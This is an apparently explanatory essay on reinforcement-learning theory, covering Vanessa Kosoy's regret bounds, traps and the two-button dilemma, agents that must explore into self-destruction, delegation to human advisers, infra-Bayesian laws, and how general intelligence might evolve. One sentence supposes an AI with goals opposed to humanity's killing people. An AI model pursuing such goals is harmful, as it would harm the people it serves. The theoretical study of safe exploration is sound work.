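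The commenter mainly objected to a prior that assumes good luck without explaining it. Kosoy had sketched an "optimistic" prior using a cooperative game in which one player chooses the environment, the other chooses the policy, and both want low regret. The commenter considered this a hack, like assuming that things tend to end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity. The problem appears in the two-button example, where the game has two solutions without regret. One pairs environment X with a policy of pressing A, and the other pairs environment Y with a policy of pressing B. In both, the agent is certain, without evidence, that the button it will press leads to heaven.

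Kosoy agreed that the commenter's physical principles were reasonable. She added that evolution should produce a prior that is simple enough to find and gives high probability to the true environment. It should also be approximately learnable, because otherwise good predictions would not lead to good performance. This would explain why successful animals have favorable priors, but it assumes a world in which such priors work.

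Kosoy also used the history of science to defend optimism. The scientists who first experimented with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably did not know enough physics to be sure that they would not destroy the world. They had few other ways to make progress, and an agent with Bayesian paranoia would never have begun. As far as she knew, the first physics experiment to cause serious worry was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, unless one counts Edward Teller's suggestion during the Manhattan Project that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In both cases, physicists worried because they already knew enough to identify a specific danger. She concluded that some optimism in advance of the evidence is probably correct, but she thought people still need to worry about existential risks.

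The historical record is weaker evidence than it appears, because if an experiment had destroyed the world, nobody would be left to record it. A lack of smaller, local disasters would be more informative, since people would have survived to report them. Kosoy's optimism differs from Sunehag and Hutter's, whose formalism she did not fully accept. She assumes that unknown actions are rarely traps, while their optimistic agent would press any button that might lead to heaven.

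### Exploration that ends in destruction

The commenter doubted that any asymptotically optimal agent could be useful and still have a decent chance of avoiding very bad outcomes. Two years later, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved a theorem that supports this doubt. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then under one assumption about the true environment, any given event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability 1.

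The assumption, called No Heaven, is that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching the maximum of 1. An agent that already had nearly the maximum would have no reason to explore. An event is accessible if the agent repeatedly meets a recognizable situation in which some fixed, computable plan would cause it with at least some fixed probability.

A child who wonders whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough can decide it's unlikely and never try, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to try. Suppose the agent has jumped ten times without success and never jumps again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the eleventh jump, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both, so in the second environment it would miss out on a value of 1 every time it could have jumped. An asymptotically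 optimal agent cannot keep falling short like this in any computable environment, so it must jump an eleventh time, and by the same argument a twelfth.

The agent must therefore carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these plans has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7 percent, and the number of attempts has no limit. The agent can survive only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, even on purpose, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They compare it to a mental hospital taking away patients' pens. Being unable to destroy itself does not incapacitate a chess program in any ordinary sense, but it probably would incapacitate a capable agent acting in the physical world.

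A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents if the dangerous situation takes up a positive share of the agent's time. Posterior sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this way, even when the No Heaven assumption is false.

A Bayes-optimal agent may avoid this fate because, as Orseau showed, it eventually stops exploring. In an example from the same paper, the agent has reason to test a doubtful action early on, but after a test fails at step 100, it never tries the action again. Cohen and colleagues regard this as reasonable in a dangerous world. But this behaviour depends on the agent's beliefs, and different beliefs could lead it into a trap.

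Kosoy can accept the theorem, because it applies only to agents that cannot exclude any computable environment. An agent does not need to keep jumping if its class of environments contains none that suddenly rewards the eleventh jump. The theorem makes the restriction on the class more important but doesn't show which restriction our world satisfies.

### Asking for help

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the two-button dilemma the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Most of the research it surveys avoids the problem by assuming that agents can recover from every error, or by comparing the agent only with what is still possible after its errors. Other researchers give the agent enough knowledge in advance to avoid disaster, or let it ask someone who has that knowledge.

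*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) takes this last route. It considers an agent that can either act or delegate the action to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. The adviser must never take an action that loses long-term value, and in every state it must take an optimal action with at least some small probability ε.

In the two-button example, the agent considers two hypotheses, each of which describes both the panel and the adviser. The adviser will press A if X is true and B if Y is true. Each button is unsafe under one hypothesis, so the agent delegates. The adviser presses the right button, and the agent has no regret in either environment. If the agent had to press a button at every step, it could choose without the adviser after delegating once, because the adviser's choice would have ruled out one hypothesis.

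The general algorithm is posterior sampling with a safety check. Before each action, the agent checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

Kosoy proved that the regret is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), and that with high probability the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the effective horizon grows from 100 steps to a million, the regret bound falls by a factor of ten, and the agent needs about ten times as many delegations over a horizon 10,000 times as long. The agent can also do much better than its adviser. In a bandit, for example, where no arm is a trap, even an adviser that pulls arms at random meets the conditions.

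The theorem covers finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the agent has to choose its parameters in advance based on γ. The bound grows slightly faster than N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses and every other factor set to 1, the horizon would have to exceed 10¹⁸ steps before the bound guaranteed anything.

The commenter asked in 2018 why anyone should expect to find such an adviser. If an AI is partway through building a nuclear reactor, an adviser who doesn't understand reactors cannot take over safely. Kosoy suggested that the adviser keep a diary of its reasoning. The adviser would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation, so an AI that imitates the adviser at its best would write one. She accepted that the AI would have to rely on human judgment where testing is impossible.

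Later work weakens the conditions but gives weaker guarantees. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. In every computable environment, with a bounded horizon, its probability of asking goes to zero, and it eventually achieves at least the value the mentor could get from the same position. Mentee can still enter a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs, and the theorem then guarantees only that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor could from inside the same trap. In simulations on a 10 by 10 grid with traps, Mentee did better than three asymptotically optimal agents and its mentor, who avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help in about 7 percent of steps.

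Some assumption about how knowledge carries over from one situation to another is also necessary. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) showed in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking its mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Intuitively, every new situation could be a new pair of buttons, so what the algorithm has already learned may not help. They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a class that would be learnable if no catastrophe were possible.

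Plaut and colleagues extend the approach to agents that also have to earn rewards, in environments with infinitely many states. They assume that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, and prove that its average regret relative to the mentor and how often it asks for help both go to zero. Progress can be very slow when states differ along many dimensions. With n dimensions, the bound on total regret over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Cutting the bound on average regret to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps with one dimension, and 10²² times as many with ten.

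Relying on advisers also doesn't explain how anyone first learned about the traps. Children can explore freely because their parents keep them away from fatal mistakes, but humanity as a whole had no such protector. Evolution may have supplied some of the knowledge through our genes, but Kosoy pointed out that this regress has to end somewhere. She proposed favorability to explain how it could end.

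### The password game

Ruling out traps would still not be enough for a useful guarantee. Kosoy's 2023 update describes a game in which the agent must enter a password of n + 1 binary digits, one at a time. A wrong password brings no reward and returns the agent to the start. The correct one gives a reward of 1 at every step for as long as the agent chooses to stay. The game has no traps, because the agent can always start again. Its description is also short, consisting of a few fixed rules and the password.

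The agent can only guess. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible passwords, and a systematic search tries about half of them, or 2ⁿ, on average. This is about 524,000 attempts for a 20-digit password and about 550 billion for a 40-digit one, roughly a million times as many.

One might have hoped for a bound that grows only polynomially with the length of the description:

Regret ≤ C · K^α · τ^β · T^δ, with δ < 1

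Here K is the length of the shortest description in bits, τ is roughly the number of steps needed to get from one state to another, T is the total number of steps, and C, α and β are constants. Suppose C, α and β are all 1 and δ is 1/2. For a 40-bit password, K and τ are each about 40. Over 550 billion steps, the bound allows a regret of about 1.2 billion. But the agent can try only about one password in 80, so its expected regret is at least 540 billion. With other constants, the bound still fails for long enough passwords, because the number of n-bit passwords, 2ⁿ, eventually outgrows any such bound.

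The class of all these games is still learnable, since a patient agent eventually finds any password. The average criterion would not make the search faster, because a Bayes-optimal agent needs just as many attempts if all passwords are equally likely. The example does not rule out a bound with a factor of 2^K, but such a bound would guarantee almost nothing within a realistic time for any environment with a long description.

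Kosoy proposes to fix this by dividing the description into structured and random information. Roughly, the structured part is the shortest program that, together with some input, describes the environment almost as briefly as possible. In the password game, the rules are structured and the digits are random. She hopes for a regret bound that is polynomial in the structured part and exponential only in the random part, but has not proved one. The coin inside the panel raised the same problem of which uncertainty to count as the agent's ignorance. Under this proposal, the answer would depend on a measure of complexity instead of on how someone chose to describe the environment.

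## Guarantees when the true environment is not among the hypotheses

Nearly all the guarantees discussed so far assume that the true environment belongs to the agent's hypothesis class. Learning theorists call the setting *nonrealizable* when it does not, which is the normal situation for an agent in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the world would need astronomically many states, and that the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's.

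Hypotheses about the agent itself, or about equally capable agents, raise a further problem. If an agent could always compute a correct prediction of its own next action, it could do the opposite, which is a contradiction. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe a two-player version in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, where Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that has low regret against everything in the class may not be in the class. If Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob may need one outside it to do well against her, and then Alice's assumption about Bob is false. Finding a natural class that contains strategies with low regret against all its members is called the *grain of truth problem*, which Kosoy and Pathak regard as still open despite some progress.

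Neither definition of intelligence covers environments outside the hypothesis class. A regret bound applies only to environments in the class, and a Bayesian average gives no weight to the others. An agent that does well throughout a broad class can still do poorly outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives examples for both regret-bounded and Bayes-optimal agents. The numbers below are illustrative.

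### A policy that fails on a regular sequence

Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B at each step, then observes a 0 or a 1. A gives a reward of 1 and B gives a reward of 0, whatever the agent observes. The hypothesis class consists of all bandits, so under every hypothesis the next observation depends only on the current action. One policy plays B as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and plays A forever after the first deviation.

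In a bandit, this pattern soon breaks. If B produces 0 and 1 with equal probability, the agent plays B twice on average. In the worst bandit it plays B about 2.2 times, so its regret is at most about 0.022 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0022 at γ = 0.999. The policy therefore learns the class of all bandits. But in an environment that alternates between 0 and 1 forever, it always plays B and has a regret of 1, the maximum. Adding a little noise to the sequence would not necessarily prevent this failure, because a similar policy can fail on sequences that alternate only approximately.

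We could enlarge the class to include environments with finitely many hidden states, as long as the agent can get from any state to any other. This class is still learnable and contains the alternating sequence, so a policy that learns the class must do well on that sequence. But the policy may fail on other sequences, such as the one with a 0 at every position divisible by a square above 1 and a 1 everywhere else, which begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Every environment in the class gives a long stretch of this sequence a tiny probability, so the agent's behaviour on it barely affects its regret in those environments.

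The agent's failure on the sequence of squares matters because a short program can generate that sequence, so something in the world might well produce it. Failure on only one random string would hardly matter, because the world would be very unlikely to produce that string. The explainer calls the example contrived and gives no reason to expect that training would produce such a policy. The example shows only that low regret within a class does not guarantee good behaviour outside it.

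### A Bayes-optimal agent that believes false promises

A Bayes-optimal agent avoids this failure if it is certain that its actions don't affect its observations, and if at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence nonzero probability. Playing B could then only reduce its expected reward. This guarantee no longer holds once the agent considers it possible that its actions influence later observations.

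Suppose the agent gets 0.1 for playing A and 0.9 for each observation of 1. Its actions have no effect on the observations, so it should always play A. At step n, however, the observations start to spell out a message in Morse code, promising that if the agent plays B for the next n steps, it will then see only 1s for n steps. All such promises are false, and at step 2n the agent sees, instead of the 1s, a new message whose promise covers twice as many steps.

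For each promise, the agent's prior includes a hypothesis that this promise is the first true one. These hypotheses have weights in the proportions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. All other hypotheses soon become negligible because they make such messages very unlikely. The agent therefore gives the next promise a probability of one half, however many have failed.

About half of the symbols in a message are 1s, so a true promise would add about 0.45 per step for n steps, starting n steps from now. Playing B costs 0.1 per step for n steps. The agent complies if

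½ × 0.45 × γⁿ > 0.1, which means n < 0.81/(1 − γ) approximately

It therefore keeps playing B for at least four fifths of its effective horizon, which lowers its value by at least 0.055. This loss does not go to zero as γ approaches one.

The class contains no traps, because ignoring any one promise loses the agent only a limited number of steps. The class is learnable, and the agent learns it, but it does not include the world in which every promise is false. If the agent gave that world even a small weight, it would eventually stop complying, because each broken promise halves the total weight of the hypotheses in which some promise is true.

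This prior is as contrived as the policy in the first example, and a universal prior does better on a related problem. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 1 and the odd-numbered bits follow any pattern, even one that no program can compute. Solomonoff's prior may then contain no true hypothesis. The explainer reports that *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, 2011) nevertheless proved that a normalized form of Solomonoff induction predicts a 1 at the even positions with probability approaching 1. This holds even if the odd bits repeatedly encode the false message that the next even bit will be 0.

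According to the explainer, it was not known whether Solomonoff induction also learns the right probability if each even bit is random, for example 1 with probability 2/3. The theorem also covers only prediction. An agent that acts might still give up reward now because it wrongly expects a large reward later. The explainer leaves open whether a universal prior restricted to environments without traps would prevent this.

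### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

People can learn that a hot stove burns without having a model of everything else in the kitchen. Kosoy's *infra-Bayesianism* is meant to give agents the same ability. Its hypotheses, called *laws*, restrict some features of the environment and leave the rest open. Formally, a law Λ is a convex set of environments, which means that it also contains every random mixture of its members. The score of a policy is its lowest value over the set, and regret compares this with the best score any policy can achieve:

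V(π, Λ) = the minimum of V(π, μ) over all μ in Λ

R(π, Λ) = the maximum of V(ρ, Λ) over all policies ρ, minus V(π, Λ)

The agent's regret is measured as if an opponent who knew its policy could choose any behaviour that the law allows. If every law contains only one environment, this is ordinary regret, so the two-button panel that leads to heaven or hell is still unlearnable.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the scoring rule with a well-known puzzle about bets. An urn contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a bet pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red. The agent can accept the bet at a given price or reject it. People usually value this bet and the same bet on black equally, but they value both below a bet on an urn known to contain 50 balls of each colour. No single prior can explain this, because under any prior the values of the red and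 black bets add up to $100.

A set of probabilities can explain this. If the probability of red is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest expected value of accepting the bet on red at $45 is −$5, while rejecting it has a value of 0. The agent therefore rejects the bet on red, and it rejects the bet on black at $45 for the same reason. At $35 it accepts either bet, because the expected gain is at least $5.

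Now suppose the agent can take the $45 bet on red in every round, and the probability of red is always 0.6. Accepting would earn $15 per round on average, but an agent that always rejects has no regret against the law "from 0.4 to 0.6", so this law sets a low standard. The environment also obeys the law "from 0.55 to 0.65", under which accepting earns at least $10 per round. If the class contains both laws, an agent with low regret against each must earn nearly $10 per round. Appel and Kosoy make the general point that such an agent will do at least about as well as the best guarantee under any true law in its class. The class therefore needs a true law that is informative enough, but not a complete description of the environment.

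A law of this kind can rule out the failure on the sequence of squares. Suppose the agent gets 0.2 for playing A and 0.8 for each observation of 0. The law requires every observation at a position divisible by 4 or 9 to be 0 and does not restrict the others. An agent that always plays A gets at least 0.47, because the opponent can show a 1 at no more than two thirds of the positions. A policy that always plays B on the sequence of squares gets only about 0.31. The opponent can choose that sequence, so the policy's regret against this law is at least 0.15 in the long run. A policy that learns a class containing this law therefore cannot fail in that way, even though no law in the class fully describes the sequence.

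### What has been proved

The explainer proves that every countable class of bandits with such laws is learnable if the number of actions is finite. It also reports a more general theorem by Kosoy for laws with finitely many states, provided the agent can get from any state to any other whatever the opponent does. The equivalence between low Bayesian regret and low regret against each hypothesis also holds in this setting, with the same proof.

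These results do not say how fast the agent learns. If there are only a few arms, standard algorithms for adversarial bandits already give good rates. Kosoy proves a rate for bandits that can have infinitely many arms. Up to logarithmic factors, regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Each law restricts only the average outcome of an arm, not the rest of its distribution.
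- The restrictions are linear equations, not inequalities.
- The laws depend linearly on a finite number of unknown parameters.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too sharply with it.

The second assumption excludes simple ranges such as "from 0.4 to 0.6". Kosoy found that laws that only limit the average reward often have poor regret bounds.

In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema is hard to predict and may depend on the lights, so the law specifies only the total. The algorithm keeps a set of laws that fit the average outcomes so far, picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays the best arm for it until the results can narrow the set. It is thus optimistic about which law is true, though it evaluates each law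 by its worst case.

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to many other classes. They define a coefficient that measures how much reward an agent may have to give up when its observations barely distinguish the possible laws. If this coefficient shrinks fast enough as the observations become more precise, and the agent can estimate outcomes well enough, regret over T rounds grows no faster than T raised to some power less than 1. If the coefficient shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve this. The upper and lower bounds on regret do not match exactly. In one case, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2).

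They also cover tasks made up of repeated episodes of fixed length. For S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, they prove a regret bound of order H√(S³AT), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T. Each episode starts afresh, so a mistake can do damage only in the episode where the agent makes it. Their algorithm may take far too long to run.

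Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and the laws are linear equations that meet the ball of outcomes at more than a grazing angle. The algorithm's regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than such factors, because the case includes ordinary linear bandits. Several slightly more general problems are NP-hard. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements planning by lowest expected value in a finite setting.

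### How much the guarantees exclude

The explainer calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak". An agent can satisfy them while wasting any reward that its laws did not lead it to expect. Suppose again that playing A gives 0.2 and each observation of 0 gives 0.8, but the only law in the class is that anything can happen. The best guaranteed value is 0.2, because the opponent can always show a 1. In a world where the observations alternate, the policy that plays B on alternating observations gets about 0.4 from them and gives up the 0.2 for playing A at every step. Its regret against the law is still close to zero, because it would switch to A if the opponent showed only 1s.

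The explainer illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a stove burns its hand. The rain stops and the agent finds a coin, and none of its laws explain this good luck. If the luck is worth more than avoiding a burn, the regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove. More detailed laws would help by raising the standard the agent has to meet, but nobody knows how detailed they would have to be.

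One proposed remedy is a law that limits the average harm from everything unrelated to the stove. The average must be taken over some period, and any fixed period fails in a world where the runs of good and bad luck keep getting longer. An average over the agent's whole life would depend on γ, and allowing laws to depend on γ can make a class unlearnable. Under one such law, for example, the stove burns the agent for half its expected life and then turns things to gold. The agent could test this only by spending half its life touching the stove.

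A commenter replied that the agent might touch the stove to explore. When the explainer's author objected that this agent had already learned that the stove burns, the commenter agreed that the regret bound does not forbid touching it. But a natural algorithm that meets the bound would follow the best policy for some plausible law, so it would touch the stove only if such a law favoured doing so. This defends certain algorithms, but not the bound as a definition of intelligence. The commenter also suggested requiring the agent to converge to a policy that remains optimal under small disturbances, then withdrew the idea because two laws can both be true even when no policy is optimal for both.

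An agent that minimizes its infra-Bayesian average regret can also keep complying with false promises if its prior over laws is suitably contrived. A simplicity prior might prevent this, but it might also do so for ordinary Bayesian agents.

### Agnostic guarantees

An *agnostic* guarantee makes no assumption about the environment and compares the agent with the best policy in a given set. In the first example, the set could contain two policies, always playing A and always playing B. An agent that meets Lattimore and Szepesvári's bound for two arms plays B at most about 632 times on average in 100,000 rounds, on the alternating sequence or any other. The agnostic guarantee therefore rules out a failure that the infra-Bayesian guarantee may allow.

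It works less well when there are many policies or when actions have lasting effects. If we treat each of a million policies as a separate arm, the same bound allows a regret of about 447,000 over 100,000 rounds, which guarantees nothing. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. Kosoy and Pathak add that agnostic reinforcement learning usually needs an impractical amount of data. Appel, Kosoy and Pathak all favour the infra-Bayesian approach, but these obstacles are substantial for an agent whose actions change what it can do later.

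Other researchers keep an ordinary hypothesis class and let the regret bound grow with the distance ε between the true environment and the class. In a simple form, such a bound is

Regret ≤ C√T + cεT

where C and c are constants. If both are 1 and ε is 0.01, the bound over a million rounds is 1,000 + 10,000. The first part becomes negligible per round as T increases, but the second always allows an average regret of 0.01. This is a useful guarantee if the class is nearly right. Appel and Kosoy object that it typically requires a model that is accurate in every state, whereas realistic models often fail in some situations. A household robot might predict objects well and people badly, so ε would be large. An infra-Bayesian robot could use a law that describes the objects and leaves the people's behaviour open, but its guarantee would then be only as good as the worst behaviour the law allows.

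## Why general intelligence could evolve in a restricted environment

Humans evolved in prehistoric surroundings but can succeed far outside them, as they did when they landed on the moon in 1969. In her 2018 post, Kosoy used this kind of success as evidence that a simple algorithm could be intelligent, and in the comments she used a closely related point to argue for regret bounds. In 2023, she drew on this kind of success again to argue for frequentist guarantees.

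### A simple core or a collection of tricks

Kosoy asked whether strong AI could rest on simple mathematical principles or would have to be an enormous kludge of heuristics found by trial and error. She thought that human success in very different environments was some evidence for simple principles, though she was less confident of this than of the claim that intelligence has a mathematical theory at all. A commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the brain's success suggests kludges work, because the brain itself looks like one that evolution put together by trial and error.

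Kosoy agreed about the trial and error but replied that we don't really know how the brain works. It might contain a simple mathematical core, with an inefficient implementation, many bugs and a great deal of old code around it, and the core might still account for the breadth of human intelligence. She then set out two views, while allowing for positions in between:

- **View A:** There is a simple algorithm that can solve any problem in some very broad natural domain, and this algorithm is what we call intelligence.
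- **View B:** Intelligence is a large collection of unrelated algorithms, each suited to its own problem, and nothing general produces them except fairly crude trial and error.

Suppose evolution tests algorithms on a limited set of problems. If View B is right, the algorithm it finds should solve those problems and almost nothing else. It is about as likely as a random algorithm to solve a much larger set. If View A is right, simple algorithms turn up more often in trial and error, so evolution has a fair chance of finding the general algorithm, which also solves the larger set. The moon landing should therefore surprise only people who hold View B.

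For example, suppose wide success has a probability of one in ten under View A and one in a million under View B. Someone who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of View B should, after observing wide success, end with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of View A.

Humans have kept solving new problems, which is hard to explain by luck, even though only a species with wide abilities can ask the question. If life arose on enough planets, some species would become able to ask it by luck even under View B. But that species should fail at most of the new problems it tries next, because past luck gives no reason to expect further success.

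A commenter found both views strange and proposed a third, that intelligence is a large number of algorithms and innovations, each of which makes an agent slightly more effective at a reasonably broad range of tasks. The commenter compared it to the human body. Our skill at handling objects comes from many bodily features that each help with many tasks, rather than from one simple principle or a separate trick for each object.

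Kosoy answered that the body plan does have a simple core: roughly a spine, two legs, two arms with a joint in the middle, and fingers. She thought this was probably enough to solve, at least crudely, nearly all the manipulation problems that humans can. The remaining details make the body more efficient and deal with the properties of muscle and other tissue, much as a program has to suit its hardware. She accepted that the third view was plausible, but expected only a few of the innovations to matter if we ignore polynomial differences in algorithms' running time and logarithmic factors in their regret.

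By Kosoy's standard, an algorithm that takes n³ steps is as good as one that takes n², although the first takes a thousand times as long when n = 1,000. That difference matters in natural selection, because an animal that needed a thousand times as long to recognise a leopard would not survive. Kosoy's answer therefore suits a theory of what intelligence is better than an account of how it evolved, since many of the details she sets aside would determine which animals had offspring.

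The third view also explains the moon landing. Suppose evolution has accumulated 100 innovations and each helps with three tasks in ten, whether or not anyone's ancestors ever faced them. A new task then benefits from about 30 innovations. Under View B, where each algorithm serves one problem, it would benefit from none. The moon landing is therefore strong evidence against View B, but it does little to distinguish View A from the third view.

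The history of brains might help to decide whether general intelligence has a simple core or depends on many innovations. If there is a simple core, it should make sense to ask when it appeared, for example with the first vertebrates, the first mammals or the social primates, but many innovations may have no such moment. A position in between is also possible, with more than one algorithm but far fewer than one for each problem. For example, *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes the human brain as running several interconnected learning and inference algorithms centred on the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, with other things going on elsewhere.

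### The exchange about evolution

Kosoy argued that a frequentist property would make it easier to explain how general intelligence could evolve in a rather restricted environment. She used "general intelligence" to mean Bayes-optimality, or at least good performance, under a universal or nearly universal prior.

The commenter described how evolution could produce general intelligence without such a property. Suppose there is a simple algorithm that takes a prior as input and resembles AIXI, but is adapted to an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. If some simple prior makes an animal with this algorithm do well in our world, evolution may produce that animal.

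Kosoy answered that the agent's success in our world must not be just a coincidence. For example, she said, people fear that an AI with goals opposed to ours would very probably kill us in this universe, and not merely in other universes that might have existed. She added that Bayesian paranoia often makes agents with simple priors do very badly in particular worlds.

The commenter replied that evolution removes the coincidence, because it tries many simple priors and keeps one that works. But the commenter also came to see Kosoy's point better and granted that the existence of a simple prior that does well in our universe still needs explaining. Bayesian theory cannot prove that such a prior exists. The closest the commenter could come to a proof was that, if physics is simple enough, an agent with unlimited computing power can be born knowing it. The commenter knew of no similar argument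 for agents with limited computing power.

Chess shows why limits on computation matter. The rules fit on a page, but a beginner who has memorised them still plays badly, because working out their consequences takes an enormous amount of computation. An animal born knowing the equations of physics would likewise have no time to calculate where a deer will run. It needs a prior about deer, and a useful one may not be simple even though physics is.

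The evidence that Jessica Taylor wrote the replies to Kosoy is indirect. Kosoy later added a note to her post crediting Taylor with the discussion of the adviser's diary, and the commenter on evolution took the same side in the same debate. The objection about kludges and the third view may have come from someone else.

### What a guarantee leaves unexplained

Suppose an agent has low regret in every environment of a class, and the class contains both the ancestral environment and the modern one. The guarantee then explains why the agent does well in both. It does not explain why natural selection would produce this agent instead of a specialist that behaves perfectly in the ancestral environment from birth. The following values are invented:

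| Agent | Value in the ancestral environment | Value in a new environment |
|---|---|---|
| General learner | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Specialist | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The general learner loses 0.05 in its home environment because it has to find out things that the specialist already knows. Selection acts only on the values in the middle column. The guarantee in the new environment makes no difference because none of the population lives there yet. If the number of offspring is proportional to value, a population that starts with 99 learners for each specialist will have more specialists than learners within 100 generations, and about 290 specialists for each learner after 200.

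Kosoy's argument therefore also needs the premise that evolution is much less likely to find the specialist than the general learner. Under View A, this could be true because the general algorithm is simple. Suppose, for example, that selection finds an n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the general program takes 60 bits and the specialist takes 80, selection is 2²⁰, or about a million, times more likely to find the general program. If the specialist takes only 50 bits, selection is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times more likely to find the specialist.

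A difference of 20 bits can also protect the general learner after it has spread. Suppose a program as short as the general one turns up once in 1,000 generations. The 80-bit specialist would then turn up about once in a billion generations, which at 20 years per generation is longer than the age of the universe. But these odds are for one specific 80-bit program. If a million different 80-bit programs produced good specialists, evolution would be about as likely to find one of them as to find the 60-bit general program.

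As with Legg and Hutter's measure, a different choice of machine could reverse either result. But here nature fixes the machine. The relevant quantity is the amount of genetic change needed to build a particular kind of brain through the ordinary growth of an embryo, which biologists could in principle investigate.

A specialist needs more bits when its environment has many arbitrary details. For example, an animal might live among 1,000 plants, each either wholesome or mildly poisonous, with no pattern to tell them apart. An inborn list of the good ones takes 1,000 bits. A learner needs only a rule such as "avoid whatever made you ill", which might take 200 bits, although it will get some stomach aches while learning. With only 100 plants, the list takes 100 bits, which is fewer than the rule. The list also goes out of date when new plants arrive. An environment that is restricted in area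 can therefore still favour learning if it contains enough detail.

This comparison explains why a learner might beat a specialist, but the learner could still be a narrow one that only knows how to learn about plants. Sunehag and Hutter's bound on the errors of an optimistic agent grows with the number of environments in its class, so an agent that considers many irrelevant environments may take longer to learn about its own. For selection to favour a broad class, the broad class must be easier to specify than a narrow one. For example, "Objects keep moving until something stops them" is shorter than the same rule with a list of the objects to which it applies. But someone who defends the frequentist account this way relies on simplicity, much as the commenter relied on simple priors.

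The rule that shorter programs are more likely is doubtful as a model of evolution, because evolution makes small changes to existing animals and keeps those that help, rather than drawing complete programs at random. If every correct bit of the 80-bit specialist brings some benefit, selection can assemble it in about 80 successful steps. If the 60-bit general program is useless until its last bit is in place, it can only arise by chance, which would take around 10¹⁸ attempts. A short program can therefore be harder to evolve than a long one. The third view fits gradual selection best, because each innovation helps as soon as it appears. View A is also compatible with gradual selection if a rough version of the simple core was already useful.

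### The weight of environments that nobody has met

In the commenter's account, evolution adjusts the prior and the animal then learns from experience. Computer scientists study a similar arrangement called *meta-learning*, in which a slow outer process adjusts a learner over many tasks so that it learns each new task faster. In *Meta-learning and the evolution of cognition*, Veit and Browning (2024) connect this research to work on animal behaviour and cognition. They consider it a promising framework for parts of decision-making that still lack a satisfactory explanation.

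An outer process can adjust a prior only through the tasks that the process includes. Suppose two animals behave identically in the ancestral environment, but one animal's prior gives environments like the moon a total weight of one in a hundred and the other's gives them none. They leave the same number of offspring, so selection cannot favour either. The difference could be decisive on the moon, because a Bayes-optimal agent's regret bound in an environment gets weaker as the weight of that environment falls. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), an interview about her later theory, Kosoy said that Bayesian guarantees cover only environments that match something in the prior.

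A preference for simplicity could determine how much weight an agent gives each hypothesis. "The same laws hold everywhere" is a shorter hypothesis than "these laws hold in this valley, and different ones hold beyond the hills". If describing the exception takes 20 extra bits, a simplicity prior gives the second hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent with this prior would learn the laws in the valley and expect them to hold elsewhere.

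But evolution selects priors that are simple to build, and these do not always favour simple environments. For example, "everything unfamiliar is fatal" is a simple prior to build. An animal with this prior stays in its valley and eats what its mother ate, so it never learns that the next valley is safe, yet it may do as well as its more curious neighbours. The commenter's account therefore holds only if something in the ancestral environment put such animals at a disadvantage.

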